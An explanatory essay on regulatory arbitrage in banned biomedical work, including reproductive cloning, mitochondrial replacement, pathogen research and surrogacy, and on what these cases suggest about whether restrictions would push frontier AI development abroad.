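# Banned research and medical procedures that moved to permissive countries, and what they suggest about frontier AI

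## How work leaves a country that bans it

When a country forbids a risky experiment or medical procedure, the work may stop or it may move to another country. Laws on research and medicine are national, and they differ a good deal. In Canada, for example, paid surrogacy (carrying a child for other people in return for money) is a crime, while southern California is an international centre for fertility services, including surrogacy. Choosing where to do something because the rules there are looser is called regulatory arbitrage. The origin country is the one whose ban or restriction people leave behind, and the destination country is the one where they then do the work.

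Most legal writing on the subject began with patients. *Circumvention Tourism* (Cohen, 2012) uses its title phrase for travel to get a medical service that is legal in the destination country but illegal at home. Its examples include an Irish woman who boards a Dutch-flagged ship for an abortion, which Irish law then prohibited, and a Canadian couple who hire a surrogate in the Indian town of Anand. Later authors have broadened the term. *I didn’t have to prove to anybody*, a study of Canadians who go abroad for weight-loss surgery, also applies it to travel for care that patients can't get at home because of administrative barriers.

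Doctors can travel too. In 2016, news broke that an American-led team had gone to Mexico to complete a procedure that United States law blocked. Adashi and Cohen (2018) wrote in *Preventing Mitochondrial Disease* that the episode put in doubt "the regulatory utility of a national moratorium" when patients cross borders so readily.

Travel alone is weak evidence that a ban drove patients abroad, though, because they may go for other reasons. The registry report *ART in Europe, 2019* lists 33,003 cycles of cross-border fertility treatment, reported by thirteen countries for 2019. Patients' most common reason for travelling was a lower price (43.0%), followed by poor quality of treatment at home (29.7%). Only 13.8% said the treatment was illegal in their own country, down from 21.1% the year before.

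The evidence below comes from six biomedical cases: reproductive cloning, unapproved stem-cell treatments, mitochondrial replacement, germline gene editing, contested pathogen research and commercial surrogacy. People now ask whether restrictions would also push frontier AI work abroad. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which need very large computing clusters to train. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports this warning but doubts it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, cautions that overly strict UK rules might deprive people there of the technology's benefits and do little to lower the risk worldwide.

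### Four kinds of restriction

People use the word "banned" for at least four different situations, and these leave very different amounts of room at home.

A criminal ban makes an act an offence regardless of who performs it or pays for it. Breaking the ban can bring a fine or a prison sentence, and *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* calls this kind of rule hard law. Such bans can be worded very broadly. South Africa's statute on reproductive cloning (making a child with the nuclear DNA of one existing or past person) prohibits manipulating genetic material for that purpose, as well as "any activity, including nuclear transfer or embryo splitting" with the same aim, as quoted in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*.

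Even a ban of this kind normally applies only within the country. According to Cohen, customary international law allows a country to extend its criminal prohibitions to what its citizens do abroad, but doesn't require it to. Cohen thinks countries should pass such extraterritorial laws far more often than they do. Without one, a citizen can go abroad, do legally what is banned at home, and return without having committed a crime in either country.

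Many medical treatments need government approval, so a government can block one without banning it by withholding that approval. Mitochondrial replacement is the clearest American example. The technique is meant to keep a mother from passing on a mitochondrial disease. It moves the nuclear DNA of an egg or early embryo into a donor's egg or embryo that has different mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Since December 2015, a provision in Congress's annual spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, from accepting applications for clinical research with the technique. Such research therefore "cannot legally proceed" in the United States, according to the FDA's *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*. A patient would find this hard to tell from a ban, but the provision does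 not make the technique a crime or cover laboratory experiments on eggs, and Congress has to renew it every year.

A funding pause is looser still. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new money for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread better among them through the air. Researchers with other funding were only encouraged to stop voluntarily, so a laboratory with a private donor could have run the same experiments in the same building and stayed within the rules. In questions and answers issued that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had halted affected work under existing federal contracts, but that the pause was voluntary for holders of existing federal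 grants. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had at first identified 18 projects that might fall within the terms. The head of a funding agency could exempt urgent work.

The last kind is the professional norm: a statement by a scientific society, a code of conduct, or a moratorium agreed among researchers. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* compared statements on heritable gene editing from scientific and ethics bodies and found that most expressly opposed it for the time being. Norms can hold for a while. In 2012, news that two groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). A scientist who ignores a norm may lose the respect of colleagues, and perhaps a job or a publication, but breaks no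 law. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* makes the same point about international guidance in general, which cannot enforce itself and depends on each country to adopt it.

So only the criminal ban forbids the work outright. The other three withhold something the work usually needs, and a determined researcher can sometimes find a substitute without moving abroad. If a funding pause sends nobody abroad, the reason may be that finding private money at home was easier than moving, in which case the example is weak evidence of what a criminal ban would have done.

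In practice, countries also combine these restrictions. Araki and Ishii (2014), in *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, sorted 39 countries by their rules on germline modification, which means making heritable changes to the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo. They counted 25 with a ban in legislation and four (China, India, Ireland and Japan) with a ban only in guidelines, which they describe as less enforceable and easier to amend. Nine were ambiguous. The United States was the only country classed as "restrictive", because no statute prohibited the work but FDA oversight and funding guidelines together amounted to a temporary moratorium.

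### What moves

At least five things can cross the border, alone or together. The examples in the next paragraph are invented.

When a country bans a procedure or experiment, patients, practitioners, money, materials or whole businesses can move abroad. A woman whose country forbids egg donation can fly abroad, become pregnant with a donor's egg and return home. A surgeon whose regulator has turned down a trial of a new implant can rent an operating theatre overseas for one week a month and treat people who live there. A charity can pay a foreign university to run an experiment that is prohibited at home, without anyone travelling. A clinic can freeze a couple's embryos and courier them to a partner across the border, which carries out the one step that is illegal at home. A company can close its clinic, register in another country and take its staff, equipment and waiting list with it.

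How much control the origin country keeps depends on what leaves. A patient comes home, where the police and family courts can reach them. A practitioner often still has a licence or university post to lose. Payments pass through banks and frozen embryos pass through customs, where the country can intervene. A business that has left entirely escapes most of these controls, but it is by far the most expensive thing to move, while a patient needs little more than a plane ticket and the clinic's fee.

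The burden on the destination country varies too. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* (Chan, Palacios-González and Medina Arellano, 2017) argues that ethicists have studied travelling patients at length but largely neglected travelling scientists. A visiting team takes up the time of regulators who may already be overworked. If its work causes a scandal, the destination's legislature may tighten the law, forcing local researchers, who can seldom afford to go elsewhere, to stop their work.

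Patients, money and materials can all move in a single case. *Reprowebs* (König and Jacobson, 2021) describes Aviad and Paul, an Israeli and a German who lived in Germany and wanted a child. Germany prohibited all surrogacy, and Israel at the time denied it to gay couples. They used eggs from a South African donor and a surrogate in India, who did not become pregnant. Before they could try again, India closed surrogacy to gay men, so they shipped their remaining frozen embryos to California. That attempt also failed, but they had twins after a later one with an American egg donor. König and Jacobson describe the whole industry as elastic, in that when one centre closes another may open, often just across the border. Some Indian clinics shifted part of their activity to Kenya.

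### Where it can go

The work moves to a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country or state that allows the work, has no law on it, or does not enforce the law it has.

A country can allow a procedure and still regulate it tightly. The United Kingdom passed legislation allowing mitochondrial replacement in 2015. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022), a clinic needs a licence from the national fertility regulator, must apply again for each treatment, and may use the technique only to prevent mitochondrial disease. By early 2022, one clinic held a licence. Britain still counts as permissive here because the work is legal there.

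At least for new techniques, more countries have no law than openly permit the work. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* summarises a 2020 survey of 106 countries. Fifty-six had no policy on editing embryos in the laboratory with no pregnancy intended, and 11 permitted it. Seventy-five prohibited editing meant to produce a child (five of them with possible exceptions), and none permitted it. On that count, anyone who wanted to make a gene-edited child in 2020 would have had to rely on a lack of policy or on weak enforcement.

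Johnson and Bowman argue, however, that few new techniques are completely unregulated, even when no law mentions them, because older rules on medical research, fertility clinics or consumer protection usually apply. They call this inherited regulation. Chan and colleagues add that a legislature sometimes leaves a gap on purpose, as a truce between camps that cannot yet agree.

The third position, a law that exists but isn't enforced, is the hardest to see from outside. Cohen notes in his essay *Medical Tourism* that selling an organ is illegal in every country except Iran. Patients still travel to buy kidneys. He left such cases out of his 2012 article because the act is a crime both in the patient's home country and at the destination. They belong in any count of where banned work goes, because the patient still gets the kidney by going abroad.

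Outsiders also mistake an unenforced law for no law. One of the scientists behind the Mexican procedure said his team went there because Mexico had no rules. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017) concludes that federal law prohibits some uses of the technique and state law prohibits others. Experts can disagree about how to classify a country's rules. Araki and Ishii list Japan and India among the countries that ban germline modification through guidelines, while an article in The Conversation describes both countries' rules as "ambiguous or unenforceable."

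A country can be permissive because it has chosen to allow the work, because it has no law against it, or because it doesn't enforce the law it has. All three let people do the work with little fear of punishment, but they differ in how the work can be stopped. A country that chose to allow it has to reverse that decision, and a licensed industry may lobby against the change. A country with no law has to pass one, which can take years. Where a law exists but isn't enforced, a prosecutor can end the work in a week.

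### Who bears the harm

When banned work moves abroad, how much the move matters depends on who gets hurt if the work goes wrong. An adult might fly abroad for an injection of cells that no regulator has tested. If it injures her, she bears most of the harm, and she chose the risk, though perhaps on bad information. Her country's ban failed to protect her, but it protected everyone who stayed home because the trip was too expensive or too much trouble.

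Reproductive medicine fits this description less well. The child has no choice, and a surrogate or egg donor may have had little. Johnson and Bowman point out that girls born after mitochondrial replacement could also pass any resulting problem on to their own children. Still, the harm stays within particular families. Cohen argues that the case for pursuing citizens for what they do abroad depends partly on such details, including why the origin country banned the act and the victim's citizenship.

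Pathogen research differs because an altered virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people who have never heard of the experiment, including people in a country that banned it. The U.S. government limited its 2014 pause to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses because they spread easily from person to person through the air, and it explained that a pandemic of any of them could have serious consequences "both nationally and globally".

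A ban that keeps nine in ten would-be travellers at home mostly succeeds if the travellers would mainly have harmed themselves. But if the harm can cross borders, a single laboratory in a permissive jurisdiction may be enough to undo the restraint of all the others, and the ban could even make things worse if the work moves somewhere with poorer containment. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which a group acts too often because any one member can act alone for all.

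## Two opposing readings of the biomedical record

People who look to biomedicine for lessons about AI tend to draw one of two conclusions. On the leakage reading, a ban in most countries only determines where the work happens, because the most permissive country capable of hosting it decides for everyone whether it happens. On the restraint reading, prohibitions and professional norms can hold across borders, and humanity has refrained from pursuing some technologies that it could have pursued. Both sides take most of their arguments from outside medicine, including philosophy, competition law and the history of nuclear power.

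### The most permissive capable country decides

The theoretical case for leakage rests on the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The average global temperature drops by almost one degree despite the nineteen refusals.

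In this example, every actor wants only the common good, and each one's estimate of the plan's value is as likely to be too high as too low. The group still acts too often, because the actor with the highest estimate decides whether the plan goes ahead, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

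In the mathematical version, a plan has some true value, which is negative if the plan would do harm. Each actor sees that value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the total comes out positive. Let p be the chance that any one actor makes this mistake about a harmful plan. If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

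1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the plan's true value is −1. A lone actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about half, and it approaches certainty as more join.

The same formula applies to countries deciding whether to allow an experiment that others have banned. If each of 190 countries had an independent 1% chance of allowing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85%. If only five countries could host the work, and each still had a 1% chance of allowing it, that chance would be about 5%.

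National law doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone tempted to act alone should often defer to existing institutions such as laws. But they point out that deferring to national laws on international matters recreates the curse between nations, since the nation with the most favourable view of the plan is the most likely to allow it. A scientist who can choose where to work can obey the law scrupulously and still go ahead if any one of about 190 countries permits it.

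The paper offers other remedies. The actors could share their evidence or each set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, two actors should each require an estimated value above 0.54, and four actors a value above 1. The actors could also agree to decide together, as a large group of American microbiologists did in mid-1974. They stopped recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

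All of this depends on goodwill. In the paper's own example, four of five nations agree to abide by a majority vote on a geoengineering project, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The paper discusses whether the fifth should be allowed to vote, but nothing in the voting procedure would stop it from acting.

Destination countries may not be trying to serve the common good. A government that welcomes foreign patients for the fees and jobs isn't weighing the world's interests, so it hasn't misjudged them. The formula still applies because it doesn't depend on anyone's reasons, but p is probably higher for such a government, and an appeal to conform is less likely to work.

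Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* discusses a broader idea of Bostrom's, the technology completion conjecture. It holds that if science and technology don't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg finds many restrictions that failed. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption through export controls (laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require a license to do so), but code was too easy to carry across borders. Decades of effort against recreational drugs have not prevented their widespread production and use, though they did drastically reduce scientific research on them.

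One of his examples is close to the biomedical cases. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which ruled out most federally funded embryonic stem-cell research. Private funders kept supporting the work, and American states put in their own money to keep it from moving overseas. The state funding shows that officials took the threat of relocation seriously enough to spend money preventing it, but it doesn't show that the laboratories would have left.

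### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 85% figure depends heavily on the assumption that countries decide independently, which they don't really do. Legislatures copy one another's statutes, their scientific advisers read the same journals, and a scandal in one country alarms ministers elsewhere.

Suppose that nine times out of ten world opinion is so hostile to an experiment that no country will allow it, and that the tenth time opinion softens and each country has a 10% chance of allowing it. Each country's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 190 allows the experiment is about 10%, compared with 85% if each decided independently. If every country always made the same choice, it would be 1%. A shared taboo can therefore protect people far better than the number of countries would suggest, but it can also weaken in many countries at once because their decisions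 depend on the same world opinion.

The host has to be capable as well as willing. A country with no law on cloning, no suitable laboratory and no trained embryologists adds nothing to N. For medical procedures, though, visitors can bring the missing skills. The American-led team that went to Mexico to complete a mitochondrial replacement brought its own expertise, so Mexico did not need to have developed the technique. N may be close to the number of countries with a decent fertility clinic for a procedure like that, but only a handful for work that needs an enormous and specialised industrial plant.

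Countries also differ in how willing they are to allow the work. If four of the five capable countries each have a 1% chance of allowing it and the fifth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one allows it is about 52%, nearly all of it due to the fifth. People who expect leakage therefore care much more about the most willing country than the average one. They can also point out that governments make these choices repeatedly. If each of five countries has an independent 1% chance per year of allowing the work, the chance that at least one does so within twenty years is about 63%.

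In the other direction, the formula leaves out what happens later, when a prosecutor closes the clinic after six months and the legislature changes the law. How much this matters depends on the harm. Closing a laboratory may achieve very little if an altered virus has already escaped and started a pandemic, but if a surrogacy trade exploits poor women, closing it after three years still protects those whom agencies would have recruited later.

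Bostrom and colleagues admit, as an objection to their own proposal, that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have made the past better, because mavericks who defied their contemporaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret files on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds its case on their admission. But the objection concerns whether acting alone is bad. The leakage reading requires only that somebody will do it, and someone who admires mavericks has, if anything, more reason to expect a ban to leak.

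### Companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns, whereas in the simple model each country makes one decision and nobody reacts. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company can also leave the market.

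The game can end in four ways inside a country: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion that leaves some illegal products on sale, or withdrawal. Compliance is more likely when evading would cost more than obeying, or when companies fear that evasion will bring tougher rules later. As examples of withdrawal, Lancieri and colleagues cite Google and Meta pulling out of China rather than following its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delaying or avoiding the launch of their latest AI models in Europe.

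But a company can leave a market without moving its work. If it stays out of Europe, it can keep building the same model, and the main change is that Europeans can't buy it. That may be enough if the danger comes from using the model, but if it comes from developing the model, Europeans still bear the risk and go without the benefits.

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent evasion by aiming to treat AI providers inside and outside the Union equally and by requiring those established elsewhere to appoint an EU representative. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier work by Lancieri and others that describes such provisions as an attempt to remove opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, but it argues that similar opportunities remain.

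Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes when many governments set rules at once. Countries may keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage. They may harmonise their rules by treaty. One powerful jurisdiction may set the standard for the rest, as happened when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or the world may fragment, with companies building separate products for separate markets. Lancieri and colleagues expect a form of fragmentation in which countries cooperate only where it clearly benefits them. They note that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which rescinded several AI safety measures, may have invited companies to move operations to the United States. The permissive jurisdiction in that case is a major power with a large AI industry, unlike a small country that opens a clinic for foreigners.

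Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation. Groups of countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules to escape it, though he expects competing national interests to hinder this.

The game, unlike the curse, accounts for arbitrage being less attractive when the origin country still controls something the company wants. A developer that needs European customers can't escape European law just by moving abroad. A fertility clinic abroad is in a stronger position because its customers travel to it. The nearest medical equivalent to Europe's leverage over the developer is the extraterritorial law that Cohen favours.

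### Technologies that people left alone

The restraint reading comes from some of those who want to halt the most powerful AI. They point to human cloning and heritable genetic engineering, which humanity could have pursued and largely declined to. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, although cloning is not illegal everywhere. No army is known to have raised cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although doing so may well be technically possible. No country in the 2020 survey permitted making a gene-edited child.

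This argument doesn't require perfect enforcement. If most scientists, funders and patients come to think an act is wrong, few of them will look for a loophole, and a gap in some country's law may never matter. This is the correlated case in the arithmetic, where restraint can survive across 190 legal systems because the people who could do the work share a judgement about it.

Supporters of this argument should accept its limits. Governments that went without engineered soldiers did so by choice. The record is much less encouraging where outsiders have tried to keep a major power from a technology it badly wanted. People can also often avoid a local ban by moving, so the cloning example is better evidence for restraint by all the countries that matter than for restraint by one country alone.

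Sandberg thinks the restrictions on cloning succeeded simply because very few people wanted the technology. If he is right, cloning is weak evidence about anything that many people, or a few rich companies, want very much.

A better test would be a valuable technology that people held back from anyway. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials by Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, which studies how societies approach powerful new technologies.

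Geoengineering is the real-world counterpart of the example with twenty nations. AI Impacts estimates that it could feasibly bring annual benefits of $1–10 trillion at an annual cost of $1–10 billion. One might have expected some country to pursue it, yet even those who stand to gain most have not. Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented even the research, and opponents then cite the lack of research as a reason not to proceed.

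But the example is weaker than it looks. Blocking sunlight works within months or years, and the harm from warming is not yet very high, so AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has done it. A country that holds off today could still do it in 2040. The research taboo also depended on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

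Some countries have long given up substantial benefits by restricting nuclear power. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. It also says that such restrictions sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands of deaths a year. Norms can also be local. Building a plant is much more acceptable in France than in Italy, and France has kept reactors running despite Italy's ban.

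The restrictions may have had a wider effect by keeping costs high. Normally a technology gets cheaper as people make more of it. Nuclear power seemed to follow this pattern until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction and small-scale experiments with new designs, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. Limiting the use of a technology in enough places can therefore slow its development. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether this would apply to AI, because developers might make progress towards dangerous systems with little deployment.

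Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, are the most relevant of the three to biomedicine. AI Impacts thinks they might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after several vaccines had passed conventional tests and won approval. Such trials were uncommon, though researchers ran at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018. They seem to be rare because of ethical concerns, which are enforced by the review boards that approve medical research.

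A drug company could in principle have looked for a more permissive country. AI Impacts imagines Pfizer infecting volunteers in defiance of medical ethics and FDA standards, and suspects the company would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Moving the trial abroad might not have helped, because Pfizer would still have needed FDA approval to sell the vaccine in the United States. The EU has the same leverage over foreign AI companies.

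AI Impacts also argues that regulators can hold out against such large potential gains because caution is safer for them. People blame a regulator for an approval that goes wrong, give little credit for one that goes well, and rarely hold a regulator to account for refusing something good.

AI Impacts' largest doubt about its own evidence is whether any one actor could have captured the value of these technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been better public health, which electricity companies cannot charge for. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling vaccines two months earlier. So although the world lost a great deal, any one actor may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and notes that Microsoft had already invested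 $10 billion in OpenAI. If the earlier technologies went undeveloped mainly because nobody could profit enough from them, they are weak evidence about whether AI companies would hold back.

Its other doubts concern AI more directly. The risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so preventing most plants prevents most of the risk. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case controls as strong as those on nuclear power would not be enough. Inspectors may also struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant under construction is fairly easy to recognise. And the taboo on geoengineering took hold when the field was tiny, while many researchers have already built careers on AI.

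Sandberg looked at a wider range of bans and found that none was completely effective, but some worked much better than others. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when there was a single point of decision and enforcement. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives were strong, and when many parties were involved. The basic secrets of nuclear weapons got out, for example, but governments could still restrict raw materials and key components, and Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than law to limit the spread. He also found that research is easier to ban than the technology itself, since most researchers work openly in organisations that try to obey the law and want funding and prestige.

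### Where the two readings part

The disagreement comes down to three questions. One is whether banned work moves at all. To show leakage, we need evidence that the ban sent somebody abroad, because people in a permissive country may have done the same procedure anyway. A lack of movement doesn't prove restraint, since perhaps nobody wanted to do the work or people found a way to continue it at home.

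Another is whether anyone can stop the work once it has moved. Both sides might agree that a first case will occur somewhere but disagree about whether many more will follow. The destination country may prosecute or change its law, or the origin country may act against the people involved. If the work then ends, a ban can succeed even though some work moved abroad first. If it starts again in another country, as some surrogacy business did when Indian clinics shifted activity to Kenya, closing one destination achieves much less.

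The biomedical record alone can't show whether frontier AI shares the features that decided the earlier cases. Relocating is harder for a frontier developer, which needs a very large computing cluster, than for a fertility doctor, who needs a clinic and a few weeks abroad. People dispute whether the biggest American companies could leave the United States at all. This difficulty favours restraint, because it keeps the number of capable host countries small. But the companies want the technology far more than almost anybody has wanted a cloned child, and they expect to keep much of the profit. Also, if one system could do worldwide harm, stopping the work after the first success abroad might be too late.

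## Reproductive cloning: announced abroad, never confirmed

For several years there was little sign of restraint in human cloning, though supporters of the restraint reading often cite it. A handful of people announced that they would clone a baby, and some planned to go abroad to do it.

The public learned of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Scientists in Edinburgh had removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a body cell from another sheep and used a jolt of electricity to start it dividing. The embryo grew into a healthy lamb with the second sheep's nuclear DNA. It took 277 attempts to produce her. Governments around the world responded by hurrying to ban the same procedure in people, or said they had already banned it.

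### What the cloners claimed

Severino Antinori ran a fertility clinic in Rome. In 2001 he and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive physiologist from Kentucky, told a panel of the US National Academies that cloning would help infertile couples who had no other way to become parents. Antinori expected to carry out the first procedure within 18 months. Times Higher Education reported that he risked losing the right to practise medicine in Italy, so he planned to work in an unnamed Mediterranean country or on a boat in international waters. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) reports that both men later said they had started cloned pregnancies, but that neither announced a birth.

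The Raëlians, a religious group who said aliens had commanded them to clone people, founded Clonaid in 1997. It ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped the work, and then moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It offered no evidence, and few people believed it. A DNA test comparing each child with the person supposedly cloned would have shown whether the claims were true, but Clonaid refused independent testing, saying it had to protect the families' privacy.

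Zavos made the most detailed claim. Connor (2009), in *Fertility expert*, reported that Zavos said he had made 14 cloned human embryos and transferred 11 of them to four women, none of whom had a viable pregnancy. He had clinics in Kentucky and Cyprus but did this work at a secret laboratory, probably in the Middle East. Connor wrote that there was no cloning ban there, but Israel had a temporary ban and Egypt's health ministry had prohibited cloning research in 2003.

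His evidence was a film. Peter Williams, a documentary maker, said he had been in the laboratory when Zavos's collaborator Karl Illmensee did the cloning. The researchers and campaigners quoted in the Science Media Centre's *experts comment on the latest attempt by Dr Panayiotis Zavos to clone* were mostly scornful. They objected that Zavos had not published the work or submitted it to peer review, and Robert Winston, a fertility specialist, knew of no credible evidence that Zavos could clone anyone. Wolf Reik, who studied how cells switch genes on and off, was a little more generous, saying that someone appeared to have documented the attempts for the first time and that there was no reason to think human cloning impossible. But he added that most cloned animal embryos still died in the womb or were born with abnormalities.

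Film of somebody working at a microscope can't show whose DNA is in the embryo. Even if Williams was right about what he saw, the attempt probably had little chance of success. In the same years, mainstream researchers were trying to clone human embryos for stem cells, and their embryos stopped growing after a few divisions. The one apparent success, which the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported in 2004, turned out to be a fraud. Zavos's most advanced embryos had 32 cells and may not have been able to develop much further.

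Clonaid and Zavos said their cloning work went to places with looser rules. Nobody has shown that it produced a cloned child.

### How many countries had a ban

The announcements gave legislators a reason to close the legal gaps that would-be cloners threatened to use. Isasi, Knoppers and colleagues wrote in *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2004) that the plans of Antinori and the Raëlians had helped prompt individual countries to ban reproductive cloning.

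Most countries still had no ban on reproductive cloning. In 2004 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, counted 21 countries with an explicit ban and another eight that interpreted an existing law as a ban, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. More than 150 countries had no law on the subject. By 2007 more than 50 countries had a ban, according to a United Nations University study, and BioEdge's report on that study put the number without one at 140. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* gives an undated count of about 46 countries with a ban, less than a quarter of all countries.

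Some of the growth between 2004 and 2007 came from new bans, such as those Chile and Portugal passed in 2006. But the counts also differ because people disagree about what qualifies as a ban. The Center for Genetics and Society includes India and Mexico among countries that have passed legislation. In *Variations and voids* (2004), Pattinson and Caulfield found only guidelines in India. For Mexico, UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) cites only the penal code of the capital's federal district and some federal health laws that Mexican lawyers interpret as a ban. UNESCO's table leaves out guidelines, so it omits mainland China, although the Center for Public Integrity lists China as having outlawed reproductive cloning. Bans can also lapse. Russia passed a five-year moratorium in 2002 and had not renewed it when UNESCO made its list.

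The penalties ranged from up to three months in prison in Norway to 30 years in France. The United States had no federal law beyond limits on funding, though The New Atlantis' *Appendix* lists 17 states that prohibit cloning to produce children.

Pattinson and Caulfield surveyed 30 countries and found that none explicitly permitted reproductive cloning. Each either prohibited it or did not address it. They thought that an attempt in a country without a ban would probably provoke a rapid response from its regulators, so the lack of a ban gives anyone planning an attempt less security than it appears to.

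### Why there is no treaty

France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations in 2001. Every government that spoke on the matter opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never put it in a womb. The United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican wanted to ban that too, because it destroys embryos and because they feared that a narrower treaty would implicitly approve it. Britain, Belgium, China, Singapore and others were unwilling to give it up.

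In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question for two years, a delay the Assembly later cut to one. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asks governments to outlaw human cloning so far as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", a condition each government can interpret for itself. Britain, China, India and France voted against the declaration but restated their opposition to reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate complained that others had hijacked an initiative on which everyone had agreed.

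UNESCO then tried to revive the idea. Langlois (2017) followed the attempt in *The global governance of human cloning*, partly by observing the meetings. A working group of independent experts recommended a binding convention in 2008, only "dialogue" in 2009 after a cool reception, and a convention or moratorium in 2010. The United States, Germany and Brazil preferred to leave things as they were, and UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011 without deciding. Its bioethics committee again called for a binding ban in 2015, and governments were more sympathetic this time, but UNESCO's work programme for the next two years did not mention cloning. The nearest thing to a binding treaty was a Council of Europe protocol, which 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified when Langlois wrote.

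Langlois points out that the lack of guidance is worst for countries that have not yet written their own rules. In those countries, no law would stop someone from attempting reproductive cloning.

### Greely's puzzle

In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon reported that they had cloned human embryos and kept them alive long enough to obtain stem cells. A year later they did it with cells from adults, and other laboratories repeated the work. In January 2018 researchers in China reported the first cloned monkeys. Yet Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, wrote in February 2020 that he knew of nobody who had tried to make a cloned baby since 2013. He was more surprised that nobody had even announced a plan to try, because many people had announced such plans in the years after Dolly, when cloning a baby was probably impossible. He called this a real mystery and asked readers for explanations.

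Greely notes that cloning laws had hardly changed in two decades and that many countries still had none, so the law can't explain why the announcements stopped. Mitalipov worked in a state that UNESCO had listed as having no cloning law. He would still have had to deal with the FDA, which had closed Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, another state on that list. But the FDA has no power over clinics in other countries, and there is no sign that anyone with his skills looked for a clinic in a country without a ban.

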